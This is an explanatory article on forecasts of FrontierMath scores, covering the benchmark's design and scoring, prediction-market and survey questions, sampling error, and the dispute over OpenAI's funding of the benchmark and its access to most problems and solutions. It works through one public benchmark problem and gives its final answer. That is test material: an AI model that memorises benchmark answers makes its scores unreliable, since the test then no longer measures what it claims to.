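# Forecasts of FrontierMath scores and disputes over resolving them

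## What FrontierMath tests and what a forecast about it must specify

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released it on 8 November 2024 and publishes models' scores on it. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days, and each has an answer that a computer can check. Since the release, people have used surveys, prediction markets and expert panels to forecast what share of the problems AI would solve by a given date. Some of those forecasts ended in disagreement about the correct result.

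Epoch built the benchmark because older mathematics tests were saturated, meaning that top scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that leading models scored above 90% on two popular tests, GSM-8K and MATH, while none of the six models tested on the new problems solved more than 2% of them. OpenAI paid for the work.

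### The problems and how Epoch marks them

More than 60 mathematicians worked on the first version of FrontierMath, including professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that its answer would not be in a model's training data. It also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Other mathematicians then checked each problem for mistakes and ambiguity and rated its difficulty. When Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 5% of the problems needed correction, but by June 2026 Epoch had found errors in 42% of the set.

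One of the public examples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, labeled medium-low in difficulty, illustrates the style. The solver must count the ways to choose four 1000 by 1000 matrices that are each their own inverse. Three of the six pairs must give the same product in either order, and the other three must satisfy a more complicated equation. Choices that differ only by a change of coordinates count as one.

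Nobody could solve this problem by listing matrices, but the conditions on them are the rules for swapping neighbours in a row of five objects. Each valid choice of matrices is therefore a 1000-dimensional "representation" of the permutations of five objects. By standard theory, every such representation breaks into indivisible blocks of seven kinds, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A short program can quickly count the ways of adding blocks up to 1000, which gives the answer, 625,243,878,951.

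FrontierMath gives credit only for the final number, so a solver who suspects the link to permutations without proving it scores the same as one who understands it fully. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* acknowledges that some problems can be "cheesed" in this way, with an informal argument leading to a correct guess. The LessWrong essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that its author, who had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers, found it surprisingly hard to make creative ones in that format. He also found that o3-mini, an OpenAI model with a respectable FrontierMath score, did worse than he had in ninth grade on school competition problems that require proofs. A forecast of FrontierMath scores is therefore about reaching correct answers and applies only loosely to proving theorems.

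Epoch runs the model inside a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, instructions and a budget. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python programs, each for up to 30 seconds. It then submits the code of a function, named `answer`, that takes no input and returns an exact object, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. Marking is mechanical, with one point for a correct object and none for a wrong object or no answer. The model can use up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) on each problem, and once it has used 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message.

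### Tiers, public problems and private problems

Epoch AI sorts the problems into tiers by difficulty. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* also roughly labels Tier 3 "research level", so the boundary between Tiers 3 and 4 is less sharp than those descriptions suggest. Tiers 1–3 are the base set, and Tier 4 is a separate, harder set that Epoch added in mid-2025. A "FrontierMath score" with no tier specified nearly always means the base set.

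Twelve problems are public, as illustrations. Epoch computes its headline scores on the rest, which it calls private. "Private" here means only that the problems are unpublished, and OpenAI can see many of them. The set sizes changed with the June 2026 correction, which separates version 1 of the benchmark from version 2.

| Set | All problems | Public | Private | Weight of one private problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
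| Tiers 1–3, version 1 | 300 | 10 | 290 | 0.34 points |
| Tier 4, version 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 | 2.1 points |
| Tiers 1–3, version 2 | 295 | 10 | 285 | 0.35 points |
| Tier 4, version 2 | 43 | 2 | 41 | 2.4 points |

### How a forecasting question works

The simplest way to collect forecasts is to ask many people for a number. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland ran such a survey for AI Digest, a website of explainers about AI, between November 2024 and January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). One question was "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" Each respondent gave a median, the score they thought the actual result was equally likely to be above or below. The group's forecast was the median of those medians (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). A median is preferred to an average here because a few extreme answers barely move it.

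A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, so respondents could add an 80% credible interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Forecasters expect one in five of these intervals to miss, so a single miss is weak evidence against them, but a much higher share of misses over many intervals is a sign of overconfidence. Metaculus, a forecasting website, shows a narrower range. For its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the combined forecast of fifteen people had a median of 65.7% and quartiles of about 52% and 78.5%. That forecast gave the score only a 50% chance of landing between the quartiles, so the range isn't directly comparable to an 80% interval.

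Prediction markets express probabilities as prices. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, a "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of a tenth of a unit implies a 10% chance. That was the price at one point in *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark*, a Manifold market about 2025. Other markets divide the possible scores into ranges and price each one. Early traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gave a 50% chance to a result between 10% and 20% by the end of 2025, and a 28% chance to the next range up. One confident trader can shift the price considerably in markets this small, so the second digit of these probabilities is not very reliable.

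When a forecast's date arrives, somebody decides what the answer was. That decision is the resolution, and the rules written for it in advance are the resolution criteria. The criteria specify the source that counts, the kinds of result that qualify, and often a person to judge doubtful cases. A question can also be annulled, which means it gets no answer. This happened to the FrontierMath Tier 4 part of Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which covered the period up to September 2026.

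### What "best score" leaves open

Two people who agree on every fact about the year's models could still give different answers if asked only "What will be the best FrontierMath score by the end of the year?"

Forecasters might disagree first about whose measurement to use. An AI company can test its own model with its own scaffold, and Epoch can test the same model with a plainer one. o3-mini scored 32% in the company's test and 11% in Epoch's. Manifold's market on scores above 80% required a figure that Epoch had reported or acknowledged, whereas Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* used the highest publicly reported score, provided that experts broadly accepted it. In November 2025, less than two months before the deadline for Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, its creator had still not chosen between the two approaches. His fallback was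 to have someone uninvolved guess which model was truly best.

Scores on the base set also depend on which version of it was used. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI's early results came from a November 2024 version with 180 problems, while Epoch's later ones used the 290 private problems of the February 2025 version. The newer version had a harder mix, with Tier 1 falling from about 25% to 20% of the problems, Tier 2 falling from about 50% to 40%, and Tier 3 rising from about 25% to 40%. A model of fixed ability would probably have scored somewhat lower on it.

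A forecast must also specify the number of attempts per problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved when each gets one submitted answer. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k graded answers is right. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, run 32 times on the base set, had a pass@1 of 29% and a pass@32 of 46%. Each doubling of the attempts added less than the one before. Pooling every run of every model Epoch had on file raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%.

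The same choice can determine whether people or models score higher. Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in which eight teams of strong undergraduates and specialists had four and a half hours to work on 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19%, while OpenAI's o4-mini, with one answer per problem, solved about 22%. But the teams together solved about 35%, counting a problem as solved if at least one team solved it. Epoch found the model well behind by this measure, which is a human version of pass@8.

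Most question writers insist on pass@1 because someone who brings a new problem to a model has no answer key for picking the right answer out of 32. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market for the end of 2026 that matches a question in AI Digest's second survey, excludes pass@k on the grounds that mathematicians have to commit to a single answer, so a machine should too.

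The amount of computing a model may use is harder to specify. GPT-5 scored 25% when Epoch allowed it 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% when it allowed ten times as many. It had exceeded the smaller budget on only 3% of the problems, so part of the four-point rise was probably luck. Epoch raised its standard budget tenfold in November 2025. Tools matter too. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's pool had solved. Under the rules of the Tier 4 market for 2026, the computing may cost no more than the wages of a human who did the task equally well. That is fair in principle, but the judge has to estimate what it would cost to have a human solve each problem, and few people have been paid to attempt them.

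A forecast must also specify which version of the benchmark and which dates count. Epoch repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026 and adjusted several published scores to match, before the much larger correction in June. A question written for one version may therefore have to be settled on another. The Manifold rules allow this if the updated version is of "comparable difficulty". They also let the judge, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, count a model released in 2026 but tested after the year ended. He can adjust or discard a score if there is evidence that test problems or their answers influenced the model's training (contamination). These provisions are sensible, but each makes the outcome depend partly on Lifland's judgement, which forecasters must predict in addition to the models' mathematical performance.

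### Sampling error

Even with every rule settled, a score is partly luck. If a model gets a share p of n problems right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Epoch's score of 40.7%, which settled AI Digest's question for 2025, came from 290 problems. Its standard error is √(0.407 × 0.593/290), or about 2.9 percentage points. The usual range of two standard errors either way is about 35% to 46%.

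Strictly, that range is for a model's score on a larger set of similar problems, of which these 290 are a sample. A forecasting question is settled on the 290 themselves, where scores vary less by chance because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others never. In Epoch's repeated runs of GPT-5, a second attempt added 5.4 points to the share of problems solved. That gain is the average chance of failing a problem once and then solving it, which is also the average variance per problem. Scores from single runs should therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.054/290), or roughly 1.4 points, compared with 2.7 from the formula above. However, a "best score" is the highest of many runs by many models, so it is more likely to come from a lucky run.

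Tier 4 scores are much coarser. Version 1 has 48 private problems, so each is worth 2.1 percentage points, and a score of 19% has a standard error of almost 6 points. When OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro beat a Google model's record by one problem, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* described the lead as not statistically significant. A one-problem difference can still decide who a market pays. If two of its ranges meet at 40%, it pays one group of traders at 19 correct answers out of 48 (39.6%) and another at 20 (41.7%).

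## Forecasts made before o3 and the December 2024 result that overtook them

In November 2024, the only FrontierMath result available to forecasters was the 2% scored by the best of the first six models. On 20 December, six weeks after the benchmark's release, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. Binksmith and colleagues found that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered their survey before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores.

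The two scores are not directly comparable, though, and the mathematicians whose comments accompanied the benchmark had made few predictions that o3's result could disprove.

### The 2% baseline

Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* listed the first results. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2% of the problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o solved 1%, and xAI's Grok-2 Beta solved none. The test used about 150 problems, so 2% was about three correct answers, and Epoch's researchers acknowledged that the order of the models meant very little. They also noted that a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer to one of the solved problems accurately.

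Epoch's follow-up trials hinted that the main test understated the newest models. Epoch ran five more trials on the four problems that at least one model had solved, and o1-preview did best, despite its lower overall score. It was an early "reasoning" model, trained, like the later o3, to work through a problem at length before answering. Binksmith and colleagues told their respondents to expect o1-preview to do significantly better with more attempts.

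Besiroglu and colleagues described the test conditions as generous, with ample thinking time and a Python environment for trying out ideas. Some users of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs, disagreed in a discussion that Eric (2024) opened the day after the release, *FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema...*. Eric thought even 2% was very impressive, since he couldn't do any of the sample problems. But Auguste Poiroux pointed out that the models had one attempt per problem and a limit of 10,000 tokens, although OpenAI recommended reserving at least 25,000 for its o1 models. Claude, Grok and GPT-4o had reached the limit in more than 45% of their answers.

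That limit is a hundredth of what Epoch allows now. It probably lowered scores more than later limits did, since GPT-5 exceeded 100,000 tokens on only 3% of problems. But a model that ran out of tokens might have failed anyway, so the true baseline could have been anywhere from 2% to several times that.

### What the mathematicians expected

Besiroglu and colleagues published comments from two Fields Medalists who had looked at some of the research-level problems. Timothy Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he saw. They seemed to him to be at a different level from the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world competition for school students. He was commenting on the difficulty of problems outside his own area and made no forecast.

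Terence Tao called the problems extremely challenging and made a loose forecast. He thought that "in the near term", basically the only way to solve them without access to a real expert was to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with some AI and a lot of algebra software. He didn't say how long the near term was, so the forecast can't be scored.

Epoch AI's interviews with Tao, Gowers, Richard Borcherds (a third Fields medallist) and Evan Chen (an IMO coach) include some predictions with timelines, but these are about automating mathematical research rather than FrontierMath scores. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", with a great deal of uncertainty. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, though he allowed that a decade might be enough with investment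 on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Gowers expected AI to eventually do everything a mathematician does, but did not say when. A model could score 100% on FrontierMath without writing one proof, so o3's result did not refute any of these predictions.

Evan Chen's blog post of 10 November would have been more useful to a forecaster, although it makes no prediction. Chen explained that competition problems are supposed to need a creative idea, little calculation and no specialised knowledge. FrontierMath problems also need creativity, but they need a lot of calculation and specialised knowledge too, because a model can run code and has been trained on a huge amount of text. Language models are therefore good at two of the three things that make the problems hard for people, so Gowers' difficulty with a problem outside his area was weaker evidence about a model's ability than it seemed.

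Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told a reporter in December, before o3, that AI was a long way from answering questions like FrontierMath's, and added that he had been wrong before. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, expected machines to master the benchmark within his lifetime. Neither forecast a specific score by a specific year.

### The first markets

Traders on Manifold gave numerical forecasts and took fast progress more seriously. On 30 November 2024, three weeks before o3, the price in Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* implied a 31% chance that AI scores would rise from 2% to above 85% in about two years. Epoch estimated at the time that about 5% of the problems contained errors, so a model that got none of those marked right would have to solve 85/95, or 89%, of the sound ones. One commenter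 on the market made the same calculation and called that "basically expert level".

Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved Yes on 31 January 2025, eleven months early, when OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini. The rules accepted any credible report, including a blog post, so OpenAI's own figure was enough. Epoch's figure of 11% for the same model would not have met the threshold.

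The same rules governed Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, which received a clarification on 21 December, the day after the o3 announcement. Models could use any amount of computing. This hardly mattered while every model scored near 2%, but became very important once a company had reported a score that relied on unusually heavy computing. By July 2025 the market's probability was 58%.

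Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters, while the site's forecast of the best score for 2025 drew fifteen. It resolved No, as Epoch's best score of the year was 40.7%, less than half of what the question required. The outcome alone is little help in judging the forecasts, because a forecaster who put the chance of exceeding 85% at 1% and one who put it at 20% would both have considered No more likely. Skill on such a question means judging how low the probability should be, which o3 made harder.

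### OpenAI's 25.2%

OpenAI announced o3 on the last day of a twelve-day series of product launches but did not yet release it. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on the livestream that every existing system scored below 2% and that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, rather than during training.

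The chart showed two results for o3, a dark bar at about 7 or 8% and a lighter one at 25.2%. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, an essay on o3, supposed that the model had six tries at each problem for the lower score and took the best of 1,000 for the higher one. Those numbers resemble the 6 and 1,024 runs that o3's testers used on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The LessWrong post *o3* guessed instead that the model answered each problem 128 times and submitted its most common answer. An update to the post ruled out pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct.

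The distinction matters because only pass@1 results count for most forecasting questions. A vote produces one submitted answer, so it qualifies regardless of how much computing it used. Voting also suits FrontierMath particularly well because it is easy to check whether two runs reached the same twelve-digit number, whereas comparing two written proofs would take a careful reader. Binksmith and colleagues, whose survey excluded results that cost more than human work, entered o3 at 24% and noted that this was their best guess given the uncertainty over cost.

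The problem set had also changed. Besiroglu and colleagues had tested the first models on a version dated 22 October, whereas Epoch's documentation links OpenAI's early results to a November version with 180 problems. If OpenAI used all 180 problems, the 25.2% score must be an average over several runs or a similar estimate, because 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%.

On 21 December, in Eric's thread, Poiroux repeated his complaint about the baseline. He thought o3 was real progress, but he considered it unfair to compare 25% with a 2% from a test that used little compute, and he suspected marketing. The dark bar, at about 8%, gives a rough idea of how much the test settings matter. It is six points above the 2% baseline, a gain that a better model, a longer limit or both could explain. The remaining 17 points, about three quarters of the total gain, are the difference between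 o3's scores in two settings. Epoch's own test of the released o3 in April 2025 gave about 10%, close to the dark bar.

A forecaster predicting the best reported score a year later was still right to start from 25%, because companies would probably keep using heavy computing when it produced a better headline, and its cost was likely to fall. But for a forecast of what Epoch would measure with its own scaffold and budget, the starting point was nearer 8%.

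### Whether people over-updated

The result shocked Glazer. The next day he told the mathematician who later wrote LessWrong's essay against over-updating that he expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and take an easy gold medal. Buzzard was also surprised, because he had thought AI was still at undergraduate level, according to *Can AI do maths yet?* (2024), Best of AI's summary of his 22 December blog post. Jason Rute, another participant in Eric's thread, wondered whether AI might soon solve the kind of open problem that a graduate student tackles in a first paper.

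Within a day Glazer also published a breakdown of the problems' difficulty, which made the score less surprising. About a quarter of the problems, Tier 1, were in the style of the IMO or undergraduate courses. Half were like graduate qualifying exams, and only the last quarter resembled early research. Rute noted that Tao's and Gowers' comments applied to the hardest tier. A model could therefore, in principle, have scored 25% without solving any problems of the kind that had impressed them.

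The essay on o3 quotes Glazer's breakdown, by tier, of all the problems that Epoch had seen models solve. If o3's correct answers were distributed the same way, its success rate in each tier can be calculated. In Tier 1, for example, o3 would have earned 40% of its 25.2 points, or about 10 of the 25 available.

| Tier | Share of the benchmark | Share of solved problems | Implied success rate for o3 |
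|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 10% |

These rates are only illustrative, since Glazer's breakdown wasn't for o3 alone. They suggest that o3 failed most of the easiest problems but solved some of the hardest, which would be unusual for a mathematician. Glazer attributed most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, to "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". The "guessproof" rule, which kept out blind guesses, didn't prevent these shortcuts.

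The essay on o3 adds a reason to expect such a profile. Epoch rated each problem on the background knowledge it needed, the hours an expert would take to find the key ideas, and the hours needed to carry them out. Models already had enormous background knowledge, and o1 could carry out long calculations reliably. A problem placed in Tier 3 mainly because it needed obscure background could therefore be fairly easy for them. The essay guesses that o3 reached 25% without much creativity, which fits Chen's description of how the problems differ from the IMO's.

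In early 2025, once the public could use o3-mini, the LessWrong essay argued that people had over-updated. Its author, a former IMO silver medallist, knew of no recent IMO problem that the model could solve, although OpenAI had reported that it scored 32% on FrontierMath. He also noted that OpenAI's figure for o3-mini on Tier 3 was 28%, barely below its overall score. If the model found research-level problems hardly harder than olympiad-style ones, he argued, the score mostly reflected problems that had turned out to need few ideas. But Epoch's run of o3-mini at a medium setting found Tier 1 much easier than the rest, so this part of his argument depends on whether one trusts OpenAI's results or Epoch's.

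Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's high-scoring run had let o3-mini think for far longer than the public version could, which weakened the comparison. He had read the model's working and found that it did a pretty good job of catching its own errors and backtracking. The essay's author had tested a weaker setup than the one that scored 32%, and he accepted this as an interesting update. He kept his main point, that no outsider could tell what 32% or 60% on hidden problems implied about the model's ability to write proofs.

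He was right on that point, since IMO markers give little credit for a numerical answer without a supporting argument. Glazer's inference from one to the other failed for publicly available models, even though he knew the problems better than almost anyone.

For the FrontierMath score itself, the evidence favours people who raised their forecasts a lot. On 18 January 2025, before the o3-mini result, Manifold's market on the best performance of 2025 gave an 89% chance to a score of 30% or more. Its ranges ran from 2–5% up to 20–30%, with all higher scores in a single group, which suggests that whoever chose them thought 30% was unlikely. The market was settled on a score of 40.7%, which fell in that top group. A forecast of 85% by the end of 2025 would have been far too high.

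Glazer had credited o3 with gold-medal ability at the IMO. Other systems demonstrated that ability seven months later, in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* notes that the systems worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limits.

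## OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and its access to the problems

When OpenAI announced its score of 25.2%, it had commissioned FrontierMath, owned the problems and had most of the solutions. Many people believed at the time that the benchmark was a private test that only Epoch could run. OpenAI's involvement came out over the next five weeks, giving forecasters a reason to doubt the score that had done most to change their minds.

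### How the arrangement became public

Epoch released its paper in November 2024 without naming a funder. The contract required OpenAI's permission for any public mention of the company, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says Epoch had asked for it before the release. OpenAI gave permission only in time for the o3 announcement. On 20 December, Epoch added a footnote to the fifth version of the paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

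In mid-January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. According to a summary by the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, Epoch allegedly didn't tell them even after 20 December, when it was free to do so. Some might have refused the work if they had known, because they wanted to help measure AI progress, not help a company speed it up.

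Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied within days and apologised. He wrote that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, as *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reported on 21 January.

In its fuller clarification, which was online by 24 January, Epoch was more critical of itself than Besiroglu had been in his apology. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly, which explains why contributors never heard the name, but it didn't stop Epoch from telling them that an AI company was funding the benchmark. Many contributors didn't know even that, and Epoch alone was responsible for not telling them.

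### What OpenAI owned and what it could see

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. The investor Nat Friedman funded an earlier pilot. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. No other AI developer has the same access as OpenAI.

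The exception was a holdout set of 50 problems, and Epoch's account of it changed within a week. Besiroglu first said the set was "unseen" by OpenAI and let Epoch check models independently. Epoch's Elliot Glazer then said that the set didn't exist yet, and that Epoch couldn't vouch for o3's score until it had finished the set and tested the model on it. According to the clarification, OpenAI would receive the statements of these 50 problems too, and Epoch would keep back only the solutions.

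Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, published more than a year later, gives the most exact account of the terms. For version 1 of Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237, so Epoch held out 53 solutions rather than 50. For Tier 4, OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20. The notice now on Epoch AI's page for version 2 is vaguer. It discloses OpenAI's funding and its "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details.

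Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material to train models. Readers on LessWrong urged him to get it in writing, and one offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. Another reader, who had written problems for the benchmark, doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders could not check whether the company had kept it.

### Whether OpenAI trained on the answers

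The simplest way to misuse the access would have been to train a model on the problems and solutions. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told one of Meyer's colleagues that OpenAI should disclose whether it had done this "directly or indirectly". He also asked about data augmentation, which here would mean generating training problems similar to those in the benchmark.

OpenAI had not answered when that article appeared, but Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, did a few days later. In a statement that bruce copied into his summary, McAleese denied that the company had used FrontierMath data in any way to guide its work on o1 or o3. He said the company had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and that it hadn't trained on anything derived from FrontierMath, inspired by it or aimed at it. This answers Marcus's questions about training, but not those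 about OpenAI's business arrangements with Epoch and the advantage they gave it. The denial is specific enough that a single former employee with the logs could refute it, but it still comes from the company itself.

Glazer personally thought that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. The economist Paul Romer thought this naive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that a scientist caught lying loses a career, whereas a technology company may only need people to believe the lie until it has beaten its competitors and customers have nowhere else to go.

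Romer also dismissed the holdout set, arguing that if Epoch could get mathematicians to solve 50 problems, OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the same ones, or pay the original authors for their solutions. Epoch had paid contributors roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, so at similar rates 50 solutions would cost at most about $50,000. The holdout set therefore protects against careless use of the answers, such as accidentally including a file of solutions in the training data, but not against a company determined to cheat. Only the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 avoid this objection, because Epoch withheld their statements as well as their solutions.

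His prediction was less successful. He was certain that OpenAI would not let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the result was well below OpenAI's figure. The test wasn't quite the one Glazer had promised, because it used the released o3 rather than the December version and OpenAI had already seen the problems. But OpenAI did not prevent Epoch from publishing an unflattering result.

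The scores are evidence against the crudest form of cheating, which is training a model on the solutions. A model that had memorised the solutions would get nearly all of those problems right, but o3 got three quarters of the benchmark wrong. To cheat this way, OpenAI would have had to train on the answers and then hold the score down to a believable level. Other companies reached similar scores without the solutions. Epoch AI measured Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on Tiers 1–3, less than three points below the best score of 2025. These companies may have seen the problem statements, since Epoch has to send them to a model to test it. Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another firm's servers for data security.

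### The market on the holdout set

Manifold traders gave *Will o3 perform as well on the FrontierMath holdout dataset* a 72% chance of resolving Yes at one point in early 2025 and a 59% chance a little later. The question would resolve Yes if o3 scored between 20% and 30%, within five points of its reported 25%. It would resolve No if the score fell outside that range, if OpenAI declined the test, or if Epoch hadn't completed it by 31 December 2024. That deadline had already passed when the question opened, and two commenters assumed it should have been in 2025.

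The range was too narrow for a set of 50 problems. To score between 20% and 30%, o3 had to solve between 10 and 15 of them. Suppose that OpenAI had done nothing wrong and that o3 really could solve 25% of new problems of this kind. The chance of a Yes is then the binomial sum

P(10 ≤ X ≤ 15) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(50−k), for k from 10 to 15,

which is about 0.67. An honest model would therefore fail the test one time in three, about half the time by scoring too high. The full sampling error applies here because the 50 problems are different from the ones that produced the 25%.

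Even 67% is too high, because OpenAI's 25.2% also came from a limited number of problems, probably 180, and so has a standard error of about 3 points. Allowing for that lowers the chance of a Yes to about 61%. If Epoch had used all 53 of the problems it eventually held out, only scores from 11 to 15 would have counted as a Yes, and the chance would have been 57% even with a true rate of exactly 25%. One trader also expected Epoch to struggle to make the two sets equally hard, and thought this alone could plausibly produce a five-point difference. The price of 72% was therefore too high even for someone who trusted OpenAI completely and was sure that the test would happen.

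The question was also a poor way to detect a model that had trained on the answers. If such training had raised o3's score on the main set to 25%, its success rate on new problems would be lower. The same binomial calculation gives the chance of a Yes for several rates below 25%.

| o3's true success rate on new problems | Expected number correct out of 50 | Chance of a Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no advantage from access) | 12.5 | 67% |
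| 20% | 10 | 53% |
| 15% | 7.5 | 21% |
| 10% | 5 | 2% |

A model that got five of its 25 points from leaked answers would still pass 53% of the time, compared with 67% for a model that gained nothing from leaks. A Yes would therefore barely help anyone tell the two apart. The test could detect only very large effects. Epoch would have needed about 300 held-out problems, as many as in the whole base set, to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, so that five points would be two standard errors.

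It's unclear how Manifold finally resolved the question. In Epoch's April test, the released o3 scored about 10% on all 290 private problems, and the last row of the table shows how unlikely such a model would be to reach 20% on the holdout set. The natural resolution would have been No, but that would not have shown that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the rules compared a score from OpenAI's setup with one from a test whose computing budget they did not specify. A smaller budget can lower a score by itself.

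### Later scores on held-out problems

A fairer comparison splits one model's score from a single run into problems whose solutions OpenAI has and problems whose solutions it doesn't have, so the computing budget and scaffold are the same for both. Epoch AI published this split for GPT-5 Pro's two runs on Tier 4, counting a problem as solved if either run solved it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gave the split for GPT-5.2 Pro, and the announcement of GPT-5.4 Pro's record gave it for both Tier 4 and Tiers 1–3. Some of the counts below are calculated from the percentages.

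| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) |

On Tier 4 the models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the gap is suspiciously large. Randomly dividing the 48 problems into groups of 28 and 20 would produce a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier for models. If so, they are a poor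 control, because the difference in difficulty could hide a modest advantage on the other 28. The three Tier 4 rows also use the same 48 problems, so they aren't three independent tests.

On Tiers 1–3 the difference is in the direction that would worry a sceptic, with GPT-5.4 Pro ten points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI noted that this isn't statistically significant. The standard error of the difference is

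√(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53),

or about 7.5 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 53 held-out problems. If the whole gap were due to leaked answers, GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score of 50% would have been about 42% without them. A gap of eight points in the headline score is enough to decide many forecasting questions, and a holdout set of this size can't rule it out.

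The same split for a model from Google or Anthropic would help a great deal to explain the gap. If Gemini also scored ten points higher on the 237 problems, they would be easier, but if it scored equally well on both groups, suspicion of OpenAI would grow. Epoch's posts on these three records give the split only for OpenAI's models.

The errors that Epoch corrected in June 2026 could provide another check for memorisation. Where Epoch's stored answer was wrong, a model that had memorised it would have submitted the same wrong answer and earned a point. A model that had not memorised the answer might occasionally repeat the problem author's mistake, but it should not do so often.

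### Choosing between versions of a model

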